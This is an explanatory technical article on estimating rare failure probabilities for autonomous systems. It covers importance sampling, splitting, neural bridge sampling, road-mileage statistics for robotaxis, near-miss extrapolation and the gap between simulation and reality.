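# Rare-Event Safety Evaluation When the Simulator, the Environment Distribution or the Safety Score Is Missing or Unreliable

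## What does a rare-event safety estimate compute, and what does it take as given?

Rare-event safety evaluation estimates how often a system will fail dangerously when such failures are too rare to count in ordinary tests. Engineers use it on driver-assistance software, aircraft collision avoidance, rocket landings and communication networks, with methods from statistics and computer simulation. Testers would learn very little from a month on a test track with a car that crashes once in a hundred million miles, and driving it on public roads until it crashes would put other people at risk. They therefore run the system in a simulator, steer the simulation towards dangerous events, and then correct the estimate so that it still applies to ordinary conditions. This estimate is the failure probability p, the chance that a run in the conditions the system will normally meet ends in the dangerous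 event.

### The failure probability

For example, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in the CARLA driving simulator. Each run put OpenPilot among five other vehicles on about a kilometre of highway for at most ten seconds. Before the run, a computer randomly drew the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour. Afterwards it recorded one number, the shortest time to collision during the run. The time to collision at any moment is how many seconds the car would take to hit something if every vehicle kept moving as it was. A run counted as a failure if its shortest time to collision was below 0.1 seconds.

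Write X for the random conditions, P0 for the probability distribution they come from, f(X) for the safety score of the run, and γ for the threshold. The target is then

p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ),

the form in which O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, had already posed the problem for highway driving. Each symbol does a separate job. The simulator, hidden inside f, turns a set of conditions into a run, so that a tester can learn what would happen without a real car. P0, the environment distribution, supplies the frequencies. Without it a tester might know that the car hits a slower vehicle when low sun blinds the camera, but not whether that matters once a week or once a century. The score f reduces the whole run to one number, with higher meaning safer, and γ draws the line. At 0.1 seconds the line takes in near misses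 as well as impacts. At 0.8 seconds the event was already about ten times as common, so a failure probability quoted without its threshold means little.

OpenPilot's estimated failure rate was roughly 1 in 10,000 runs. A ten-second run at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. The method treats the system under test as a black box, using only the conditions it receives and the behaviour it produces, which is a large part of the method's appeal for software built on neural networks.

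### Why counting fails

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N sets of conditions from P0, run them all, and divide the number of failures by N. This is crude Monte Carlo. On average it gives the right answer, but for rare events the individual answers scatter badly. Each run is a biased coin toss with variance p(1−p), so the average of N runs has variance p(1−p)/N. An error of 0.0001 is trivial if p is one half and ruinous if p is 0.0001, so the useful measure is the variance relative to p². Dividing gives

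relative variance = (1−p)/(pN),

the expression that *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives for crude simulation of network faults. The trouble is the p in the denominator: the safer the system, the more runs it takes to say how safe. A typical error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, hence about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) puts the same rule in powers of ten: if p is about 10^−r, the tester needs 10^(r+2) runs.

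For OpenPilot that would be a million runs. Norden and colleagues calculated the reference value they labelled "true" from about 160,000 crude runs. The expected number of failures in that many runs is about 16, which gives a typical error of 25% by the formula. The figure of one failure per 1,250 miles is therefore rough, even if the simulator, the environment distribution and the safety score are taken as given.

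A test often produces no failures. Crude Monte Carlo then estimates the failure probability p as zero, which is not credible. It is more useful to ask how large p could be without making the absence of failures surprising. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use this rule under regulatory guidance to bound the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial.

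*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) puts the human accident rate to beat on the order of 1.5 per 100 million miles, a figure that fits deaths better than all crashes. Under the rule, a carmaker would need 200 million miles without such an event to show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse, and would have to start again after a major software update.

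### Importance sampling

In a tutorial at the 2006 Winter Simulation Conference, Tuffin and co-authors named importance sampling and splitting as the two primary ways to make rare events more frequent in a simulation. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights each result to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply in 1 run out of 1,000 under P0, and that the system fails in a tenth of those runs and in no others. Then p is 1 in 10,000. If we change the simulation so that half the runs contain a cut-in, the system fails in 5% of all runs. Cut-ins are now 500 times as common as under P0, so we weight each failure by 1/500, which again gives 1 in 10,000. Estimating p with a typical error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs this way, whereas crude counting needs a million.

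In general the tester draws conditions from a sampling distribution with density g in place of P0's density p0, and computes

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum, over the failing runs, of p0(x)/g(x).

The weight is the ratio p0(x)/g(x), so computing it requires the density p0 itself. O'Kelly and colleagues note that there is a perfect g, which draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under P0. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives p exactly, but constructing this g requires already knowing p. Practical methods instead approach it gradually. The cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used, draws a batch of runs, selects the lowest-scoring few per cent, shifts the sampling distribution towards the conditions that produced them, and repeats. In their highway tests, it produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as crude sampling.

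Arief and colleagues proved that when the sampling distribution overlooks one region of failures, the estimate can be far too low even though its error bars show no sign of a problem. To put numbers on their example, suppose a quantity follows the standard normal distribution, and failure means that it rises above 4 or falls below −3. If the tester finds only the failures above 4 and centres the sampling at 4, the estimate settles at about 1 in 32,000. The true probability is about 1 in 720, because nearly all the failures lie below −3, where this sampler would land about once in a trillion draws. Arief and colleagues' remedy is to compute an upper bound instead of a point estimate. They train a classifier that, under a condition on the shape of the failure region, never labels a failure as safe, and they sample from the larger region it labels as unsafe.

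### Splitting

Splitting needs no reweighting. It breaks one improbable event into a chain of fairly probable ones, an idea that goes back at least to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on the transmission of particles. Choose a falling series of scores L1 > L2 > ... > LK, with LK equal to γ. A run cannot score below 0.1 seconds without also scoring below 0.5 and below 1, so

p = P0(f ≤ L1) × P0(f ≤ L2 given f ≤ L1) × ... × P0(f ≤ γ given f ≤ L(K−1)).

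*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the procedure for a simulator that can stop and restart. The procedure starts M runs and saves the complete simulation state of each run when it reaches the first level. It then starts M new runs from the saved states, saves the states of those that reach the second level, and repeats this until some runs reach failure. The fraction of runs that reach the next level at each stage estimates one factor of p, and the product of these fractions estimates p.

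The saving can be very large in theory. Suppose there are four levels and a tenth of the runs in each stage pass, so that p is again 1 in 10,000. If the stages were independent, their relative variances would add, and 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all, would reduce the typical error to 10%.

In practice, the gain from splitting is smaller, because runs that restart from the same saved state resemble one another. Norden and colleagues used an adaptive variant, which sets each level by discarding a fixed share of the safest runs. It replaces them with copies of the more dangerous runs and varies the copies by small random changes consistent with P0. At the 0.1-second threshold, this cut the variance at most tenfold compared with crude Monte Carlo on the same number of runs. For thresholds above 0.8 seconds, where the event was no longer rare, crude Monte Carlo was more efficient. They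 then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling, which cut the variance about a hundredfold.

Splitting also requires a safety score that falls gradually as a run approaches failure, whereas crude counting requires only a pass-or-fail verdict on each run.

### Neural bridge sampling and the rocket

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, replaces splitting's hard cut-offs with a gradual penalty. The further a run's score lies above γ, the less weight its conditions receive, and the penalty gets stronger at each stage until failures dominate. To estimate the failure probability, the method estimates the ratio of each stage's total weight to that of the stage before, then multiplies these ratios together and by the share of failures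 in the last stage. To speed this up, the sampler uses the gradient of f to move in the direction in which the safety score drops fastest. A neural network also reshapes each stage's distribution into something close to a bell curve, so that neighbouring stages overlap more and their ratio is easier to estimate.

They tested it on a simulated rocket that must land upright on a pad of 15 metres' radius. The random conditions were wind gusts, described by five numbers for each of twenty seconds, or a hundred in all. The score was minus the distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown, with γ at −15. For a reference value, they first ran 50 million crude simulations and estimated the failure probability of the sturdier of two designs at 2.3 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 43,000. They then ran each method ten times, with a budget of 91,000 simulations per run.

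Neural bridge sampling had a relative mean-square error of 0.010, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10% of the true value. Crude Monte Carlo on the same budget had 1.10, so its typical error was about as large as the true value itself. The rocket did not meet the target of 1 failure in 100,000 landings, and of the two methods, only bridge sampling could establish this with confidence.

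The hundredfold gap probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat. Crude Monte Carlo should produce about two failures in 91,000 runs, for which the formula above gives a relative variance near 0.48. The measured value of 1.10 may be partly due to chance, because it comes from only ten repetitions with so few expected failures in each. Compared with the formula's value, the gain is closer to fiftyfold, and crude Monte Carlo would need over four million runs to match the method. Ordinary splitting reached a relative variance of 0.033 on the same rocket, so most of the improvement came from moving towards failure in stages and less from the neural network. But splitting did worse than crude Monte Carlo on MountainCar, a small control task with an oddly shaped failure region.

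The same paper compared two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 903 and 899, but the chance of a catastrophic lap was about 1 in 40,000 for the first and 1 in 105,000 for the second. Unlike crude Monte Carlo, bridge sampling could distinguish the two networks' risks, although its typical error here was still 35 to 48%.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), one referee objected that the penalty has a kink, although the sampler's mathematics assumes a smooth curve. The referee asked for tests on problems with known answers and urged the researchers not to use the algorithm on anything safety-critical. Another referee checked the proofs as far as possible and found them correct. The paper's appendix argues that a standard accept-or-reject step corrects the problem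 in the long run, and its experiments include an artificial problem with a known p of 3.6 × 10^−6, where the relative error was about 7%. The objection matters most when p is so small that the 50 million crude runs needed to check the estimate are impractical.

### What the calculation assumes

These estimates are accurate only for a simulated rocket in an invented wind. Sinha and colleagues state that they assume access to a simulator, a known P0, and a function f that scores the safety of each run. For P0, they refer the reader to system identification and generative modelling. System identification fits the parameters of a mathematical model, such as one of a car's braking response, to real measurements. Generative modelling trains a model on recorded examples, such as traffic video, to produce new ones with similar statistics.

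O'Kelly and colleagues took the second route for their highway tests and trained artificial drivers on US Department of Transportation recordings of real traffic. They conceded that p is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate P0. For the rocket, Sinha and colleagues used a formula for the wind, with gusts in three directions that strengthen in proportion to height, and they call this model simplistic. A simplistic model is acceptable in a paper about sampling, but an engineer would be wrong to take 2.3 × 10^−5 as the failure rate of a real rocket. In their closing remarks, Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulation's P0 and the real distribution could lead to overconfidence in the system under test.

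How large might the mistake be, and where would it come from? One way to see is to start from the estimate and swap in the truth one input at a time. Write p(S, P0, f) for the exact failure probability with simulator S, distribution P0 and score f, threshold included. Let R stand for the real system in the real world, Q for the conditions it will actually meet, and h for the harm that people actually want to prevent. The total error then splits into four brackets:

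p̂ − p(R, Q, h) = [p̂ − p(S, P0, f)] + [p(S, P0, f) − p(R, P0, f)] + [p(R, P0, f) − p(R, Q, f)] + [p(R, Q, f) − p(R, Q, h)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, the sampling error, the simulator error, the distribution error and the score error. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these errors can add up.

| Calculation | Failures per 10,000 runs | Error exposed by the change |
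|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a finite number of runs | 1.0 | |
| Unlimited runs, same inputs | 1.1 | Sampling: −0.1 |
| Real system in place of the simulator | 1.6 | Simulator: −0.5 |
| Real conditions in place of P0 | 4.0 | Distribution: −2.4 |
| Actual harm in place of the score | 3.0 | Score: +1.0 |

The estimate is 1.0 and the true value is 3.0, and sampling error accounts for a twentieth of the shortfall. If the estimate has a typical sampling error of 10%, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. With a hundred times as many runs, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.08 to 1.12, which is still far below 3.0.

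A tester computes the interval from the scatter among the runs, and every run uses the same simulator, the same P0 and the same score. A mistake common to all the runs shifts them all alike and adds nothing to the scatter. So the interval covers only sampling error, and it covers even that only if the sampler has reached every important kind of failure, as the missed-region example shows. Norden and colleagues say of their own method that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

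The split is partly arbitrary. Swapping the inputs in a different order would change the size of each piece but not the total, and the pieces can partly cancel, as the last two do here. The boundary between simulator and distribution also depends on how the simulation is set up. In the highway studies, the other drivers' habits were drawn at random, so an error in them belongs to P0. If the programmers had fixed those habits in the code, the same error would belong to the simulator.

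OpenPilot's estimated rate of one failure in 1,250 miles is subject to all four errors. CARLA did not model radar, which most cars running OpenPilot had, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened on the road. The other drivers were models that imitated recorded drivers, and the 0.1-second threshold counted some avoided crashes as failures. Norden and colleagues could give a confidence interval for the sampling error but had none for the other three.

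Simulation specialists have long known a version of this problem as input uncertainty. In *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020) note that more computation reduces sampling error, but only more real-world data reduces the error from estimated input distributions, which can be much larger. They construct an interval that accounts for both errors, provided that the analyst has chosen the right family of distributions and only the parameters are uncertain. A footnote excludes the abstraction errors present in any computer model. The interval therefore accounts for only part of the distribution error and assumes that the simulator and the score are correct.

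### Estimating a rate and finding a failure

Much safety testing does not estimate p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any conditions x under which the system breaks its safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such x. Failure-probability estimation adds up the probability of every such x. The last two tasks need P0. Falsification needs only a simulator and a way to recognise failure, though a score that shows how close each run came to failure makes the search much faster.

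This makes falsification the natural fallback when nobody knows the distribution. It also helps when the simulator is doubtful, because it produces a concrete case that, unlike a failure rate, a tester can replay on a track to see whether the real car fails too. Norden and colleagues note that their sampler still finds dangerous scenarios when P0 is wrong, although the probability it assigns them is then biased.

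Finding a failure does not show how often it happens. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes that falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure, often the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Norden and colleagues complain that falsifiers usually find exotic scenarios that give engineers little idea of what to fix first. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The system may be safe or the search may have been poor, and the rule of three does not apply because the runs were not independent draws from P0. In city traffic, failures certainly exist, since any car can crash if the other drivers behave badly enough. Whether to let the car onto the road depends on how often that happens, which a tester cannot estimate without P0.

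## What can be estimated when there is no simulator?

Without a simulator, a developer can still run the real system in real conditions and count the harms that occur, such as injuries and deaths involving a self-driving car. This removes simulator error, distribution error and score error, as long as the system and the places where it operates stay the same. Sampling error remains, and it can be very large for rare harms.

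### Counting crashes on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

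That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate near the human level to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about four centuries. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show, by the paper's significance test, that it was safer at all.

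Aviation had faced a harder version of this problem earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the failure rates expected of flight-control software, which are near 10^−9 per hour. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also argued that running several independently written programs and multiplying their modest failure rates together does not avoid the problem. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and checking this at such low rates takes as much testing as before.

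Road deaths are frequent by comparison, and mileage has grown much since 2016, when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi operator that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. In the table below, the rates for the first three outcomes come from Waymo, the crash counts are calculated from its rates and mileage, and the last column applies the rule of three to the human rate.

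| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, roughly | Event-free miles needed to match humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 14 million |
| Death alone | no figure | 0.011 (US deaths, 2013) | no figure | 275 million |

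Counting crashes now works for the first three outcomes. The evidence is weakest for serious injury or death, where Waymo had about 3 crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end the reduction is about 85%. A single city can still have too little data to estimate this outcome. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, with a 15% chance of having none.

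Fatal crashes alone are still too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that these figures give a higher death rate than the American average. But the 95% interval for two events over that distance runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the data are consistent with a rate one-fifth of the average or several times the average.

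The division also mixes units, because it counts every fatal crash that a Waymo was in and compares the result with deaths per mile. A crash usually involves more than one vehicle, so the rate of vehicles in crashes is higher than the rate of crashes. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 3.3 vehicles in crashes and 1.9 crashes per million miles. The mismatch therefore biases the comparison against Waymo. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At the early 2026 pace of around 17 million miles a month, Waymo would reach that total in eight or nine years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

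Waymo produces these figures about its own cars, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, uses the narratives that operators must file with the federal regulator. Many describe trivial contacts that no human driver would report, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers between July 2021 and December 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the period, but at the national rate only about 0.5 deaths would be expected in 50 million miles.

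Both analyses found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers, but they differ on which city has the larger reduction. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The institute counted police-reportable crashes and found 35% fewer in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Besides measuring different outcomes, the analyses use different human benchmarks. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, and data from more miles would not settle which benchmark is fair.

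Koopman questions the comparison because about half of Waymo's California mileage is driven with nobody inside, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall reduction. It is harder to answer Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who objects that most of the miles come from streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less and don't show how the cars would do on faster roads.

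The rules for counting can also leave out a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove round it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes like this one, in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records also omit untouched vehicles. The comparison also covers only surface streets.

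An estimate from road miles also depends on which software releases it covers. Waymo pools miles from every release because smaller batches would have less statistical power. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make the car dangerous overnight. Waymo could now do this for serious injuries. It needs 14 million miles without one to match the human rate, and its fleet drives that far in less than a month. For deaths, it would need about sixteen months of driving after each reset.

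Evidence from before deployment can reduce the miles needed to support a safety claim, but it leaves the conclusion sensitive to a single death. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from a prior confidence that the car meets an engineering goal, and derives both the miles needed to support a safety claim and the extra miles needed after a death. As a simplified example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car is ten times safer than human drivers, and see a 10% chance that it is only as safe. About 76 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95%. If someone then died, they would need another 235 million miles without a death to return to 95%.

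### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a developer who cannot wait for crashes to accumulate can use near misses to estimate the crash rate. Extreme value theory provides a way to do this. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of records.

The usual version is the peaks-over-threshold method. The tester chooses a measure of danger and a high threshold, keeps only the encounters that exceed it, and records by how much each one does. For a wide range of distributions, a theorem from the 1970s says that these excesses come close to one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, once the threshold is high enough. The chance that an encounter exceeds the threshold by more than y is then

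ζ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ζ is the share of encounters above the threshold, σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ is the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential ζe^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

Suppose σ = 0.2 seconds and the time to collision falls below one second in 0.5% of encounters, so ζ = 0.005. The danger, y, is how far the time to collision falls below one second. In a crash the time to collision is zero, so y = 1.

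| Shape ξ | Near misses per 100 that fall below 0.6 seconds | Probability of a crash per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 8.7 × 10^−5 |
| 0 | 14 | 3.4 × 10^−5 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 |

The four curves are hard to tell apart among the near misses, but the crash probabilities they give range from about 1 in 11,500 to zero. The estimate therefore depends on a parameter that the data determine poorly.

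When ξ is estimated from k near misses by maximum likelihood, the usual method, its standard error is about (1+ξ)/√k. When ξ is near zero, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 requires about 380 near misses, or 77,000 encounters at the assumed rate. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 requires roughly twice as many.

Data on that scale exist for human drivers. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest study of everyday driving, SHRP 2, which put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 Americans between 2010 and 2013. Over 34.5 million miles, it recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. Near-crashes with different causes may have different tails, so a careful analyst would fit each type separately. Turns at intersections account for 12.7% of the near-crashes, or about 890, which is just about enough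 to tell neighbouring tail shapes apart for this common manoeuvre, but a rarer manoeuvre would have too few. These data don't give the shape for an automated car, which has to be estimated from that car's own near misses. If the car drives well, it will have fewer of them per mile.

Extrapolation also doesn't always need far fewer encounters than counting crashes. If the true shape is zero and the tester has to estimate both σ and ξ, the standard large-sample formulas give a relative variance of about 82/k for the crash probability. In this example, extrapolation needs a little more than half as many encounters as counting for the same precision. If σ were 0.1, so that a crash happened once in 4.4 million encounters, it would need about a thirteenth as many as counting. The reduction is therefore largest when crashes are rarest, but then the tester has hardly any crashes to check the extrapolation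 against.

All this assumes that the formula still holds for crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, doubt this because the method relies on strong assumptions about the tail's shape that are hard to verify. They also note that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and conclude that near-miss measures rank dangers reliably but do not give the absolute risk. Even a perfect measure would answer only part of their objection. A driver who brakes late produces near misses of every severity, and the tail of those near misses gives some information about the crashes that late braking will cause. But a software fault that makes the car ignore a stopped truck may produce no near misses before the first crash.

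Extrapolation is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a car on the same roads, or for giving early warning while there are still too few crashes to count. As an estimate of the absolute failure rate, it is trustworthy only if reported with the range of plausible shapes, which includes zero in the example above.

### Reusing logs from an earlier version

A company that has driven a hundred million miles with one version of its software would like those miles to count for the next. Off-policy evaluation attempts this by reweighting the logs. A policy here is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. For each logged run, the analyst multiplies together, over all the decisions in the run,

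(probability that the new version takes the logged action) / (probability that the old version took it).

Averaging these weights over all runs, with non-failing runs counted as zero, estimates the new version's failure probability. This is importance sampling again, with the old version as the sampling distribution. The weights can be computed without a simulator because, given the same history and action, other drivers respond the same way whichever version is driving, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

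However, small differences between versions compound quickly. Suppose the old software brakes with probability 0.9 at each decision and the new software with probability 0.99. Each decision then multiplies the average squared weight by 1.09. A ten-second run with ten decisions a second has 100 decisions, so the average squared weight reaches 1.09^100, or about 5,500. A few runs with huge weights dominate the estimate, so a million logged runs are about as informative as 180 fresh ones.

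The method fails when the new version does something the old one never did. Suppose the old car never swerved for a stopped truck and the new one always does. Every logged encounter with a stopped truck gets a weight of zero, and no log records what happens after the swerve. Driving software often chooses one definite action for each input, so a run counts only if both versions would have acted identically. This excludes the most important runs, the old version's crashes, because engineers study them and change the software to act differently there. The estimated crash risk then drops to zero whether or not the new behaviour is safer. It is also zero if the logs contain no crashes, however the analyst weights them.

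Reweighting suits systems that make single, independent choices with some randomness, such as a website that picks which advertisement to show. For a car, it can help estimate the effect of a small change to one randomised decision, but it cannot use the safety record from before a major update to estimate how safe the car is afterwards.

Someone has to model what would have happened after the new version's different action. Waymo did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, by reconstructing them and replacing one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But the reconstructions are themselves simulations, and they cover only crashes that humans had, which leaves out failures such as a robotaxi stopping in a freeway lane because of a routing error.

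### Learned simulators

If nobody has written a simulator, a developer can try to train a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded video and sensor data. It predicts what a robot or car would observe next from its observations so far and the action it takes. To run a test, the developer feeds the predicted images to the control software, passes the software's chosen action back to the model, and repeats until the run ends. A person or an automated grader then decides whether the run ended in failure.

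In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used the company's video generator in place of a hand-built simulator. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of the robot's control software and five tasks. The generator predicted which versions would do better in both familiar and changed conditions, and the team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour. In early 2026 Waymo described a driving world model that generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes its cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

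Predicting which version is better is much easier than predicting a rare failure rate. If the team spread its trials evenly, each pairing of version and task got about 40, and 40 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Even all 1,600 trials together could not reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The search for unsafe behaviour is falsification, which looks for failures but does not estimate how often they occur.

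World models also learn least about rare failures, because recordings contain so few of them. Li and colleagues say of driving data in general, "We know how people drive, but not how they crash within seconds." Even a small defect in the generated video can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong. If the model makes another car vanish or pass through a barrier in 1 run out of 1,000, and each time this looks like a crash, a system that fails once in 100,000 runs will appear to fail about 100 times as often as it does. A model that tends to steer generated scenes back towards ordinary traffic would instead hide real failures. To check a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 directly, the developer would need about 300,000 real trials without a failure, which is the testing the model was meant to replace.

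## What happens to the estimate when the simulator is wrong?

Hand-built simulators have defects too, and these can make the estimated failure probability too low or too high. If the simulator is milder than reality, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, giving testers false confidence. If the simulator has artefacts, such as a parked car that flickers in and out of view, the system fails where it would be safe in reality. These false alarms lead engineers to look for faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, and recommend that testers report how often each error occurs.

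### Missed failures and false alarms

Imagine that a tester draws conditions from P0 and runs each set twice, once in the simulator and once on the road. Let m be the probability that the system fails on the road but passes in the simulator, and let a be the probability that it fails in the simulator but passes on the road. The real failures are those that also occur in simulation plus those that the simulation misses:

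p_real = P(fails in both) + m.

The failures common to both are the simulated failures minus the false alarms, or p_sim − a. Therefore

p_real = p_sim − a + m ≤ p_sim + m.

A tester who doesn't know a can leave it out and still have a valid upper bound, but leaving out m would make the bound invalid. More simulated runs make p_sim more precise but don't reduce m, which depends on what happens on the road in conditions where the simulated run ended safely. A million simulated passes are as compatible with an m of zero as with an m of 1 in 1,000, so only real tests can limit m. By the rule of three, showing that m is below one in a million takes about 3 million random paired tests without a missed failure, although statistical methods that combine real and simulated results can sometimes reduce that number.

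The simulator error, p_sim − p_real, equals a − m, where a is the probability of a failure that happens only in simulation and m is the probability of one that happens only in reality. If a and m are equal, the simulated failure rate is exactly right, even if none of the simulated failures would happen on the road. In that case, if engineers changed the software to avoid the simulated failures, the estimated rate would fall but the real rate would stay the same.

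### Why rare-event methods collect artefacts

Suppose that a car really fails once in a million runs and that the simulator reproduces all of these failures. In 1 run out of 100,000, however, a glitch in the simulator causes a crash that would not happen on the road. The simulated failure probability is then

0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011,

which is 11 times too high, and ten out of every eleven simulated failures are spurious. The same glitch would raise the estimate for a car that fails once in a hundred runs by only a tenth of a per cent.

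Searching for failures also makes the tester much more likely to run into the glitch. The glitch has a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 crude Monte Carlo runs. But importance sampling and splitting steer runs towards whatever lowers the safety score, and a glitch lowers it just as a real hazard does. If most of the lowest-scoring runs come from the glitch, the cross-entropy method may use its runs there and miss the region where the real failures lie.

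Sorting the failures afterwards only partly solves the problem. If the sampler finds 110 failures in the proportions above and the tester correctly discards the 100 spurious ones, only 10 remain. With equal weights, the typical sampling error rises from about 10% to 32%. Rerunning the failures in a second simulator can help identify the spurious ones, because two programs are unlikely to share the same glitch. But both may well leave out the same real effect, such as low sun blinding the camera, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with reality. Missed failures are harder to find than false alarms because they are among the runs that passed, not on the list of failures to inspect.

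### The same car in simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both kinds of error when they tested two driving systems on a model car on indoor tracks. The first system was a neural network trained on nearly 180,000 images from the real car to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The second used a depth sensor to find obstacles, then planned and followed a path around them.

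The researchers built a digital copy of the car and its surroundings, then compared four kinds of test. In full simulation, both the car and its sensor readings were artificial. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drove, but its software received simulated sensor readings. In mixed reality, the software received real sensor readings with simulated objects added. The fourth was an ordinary real-world test. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

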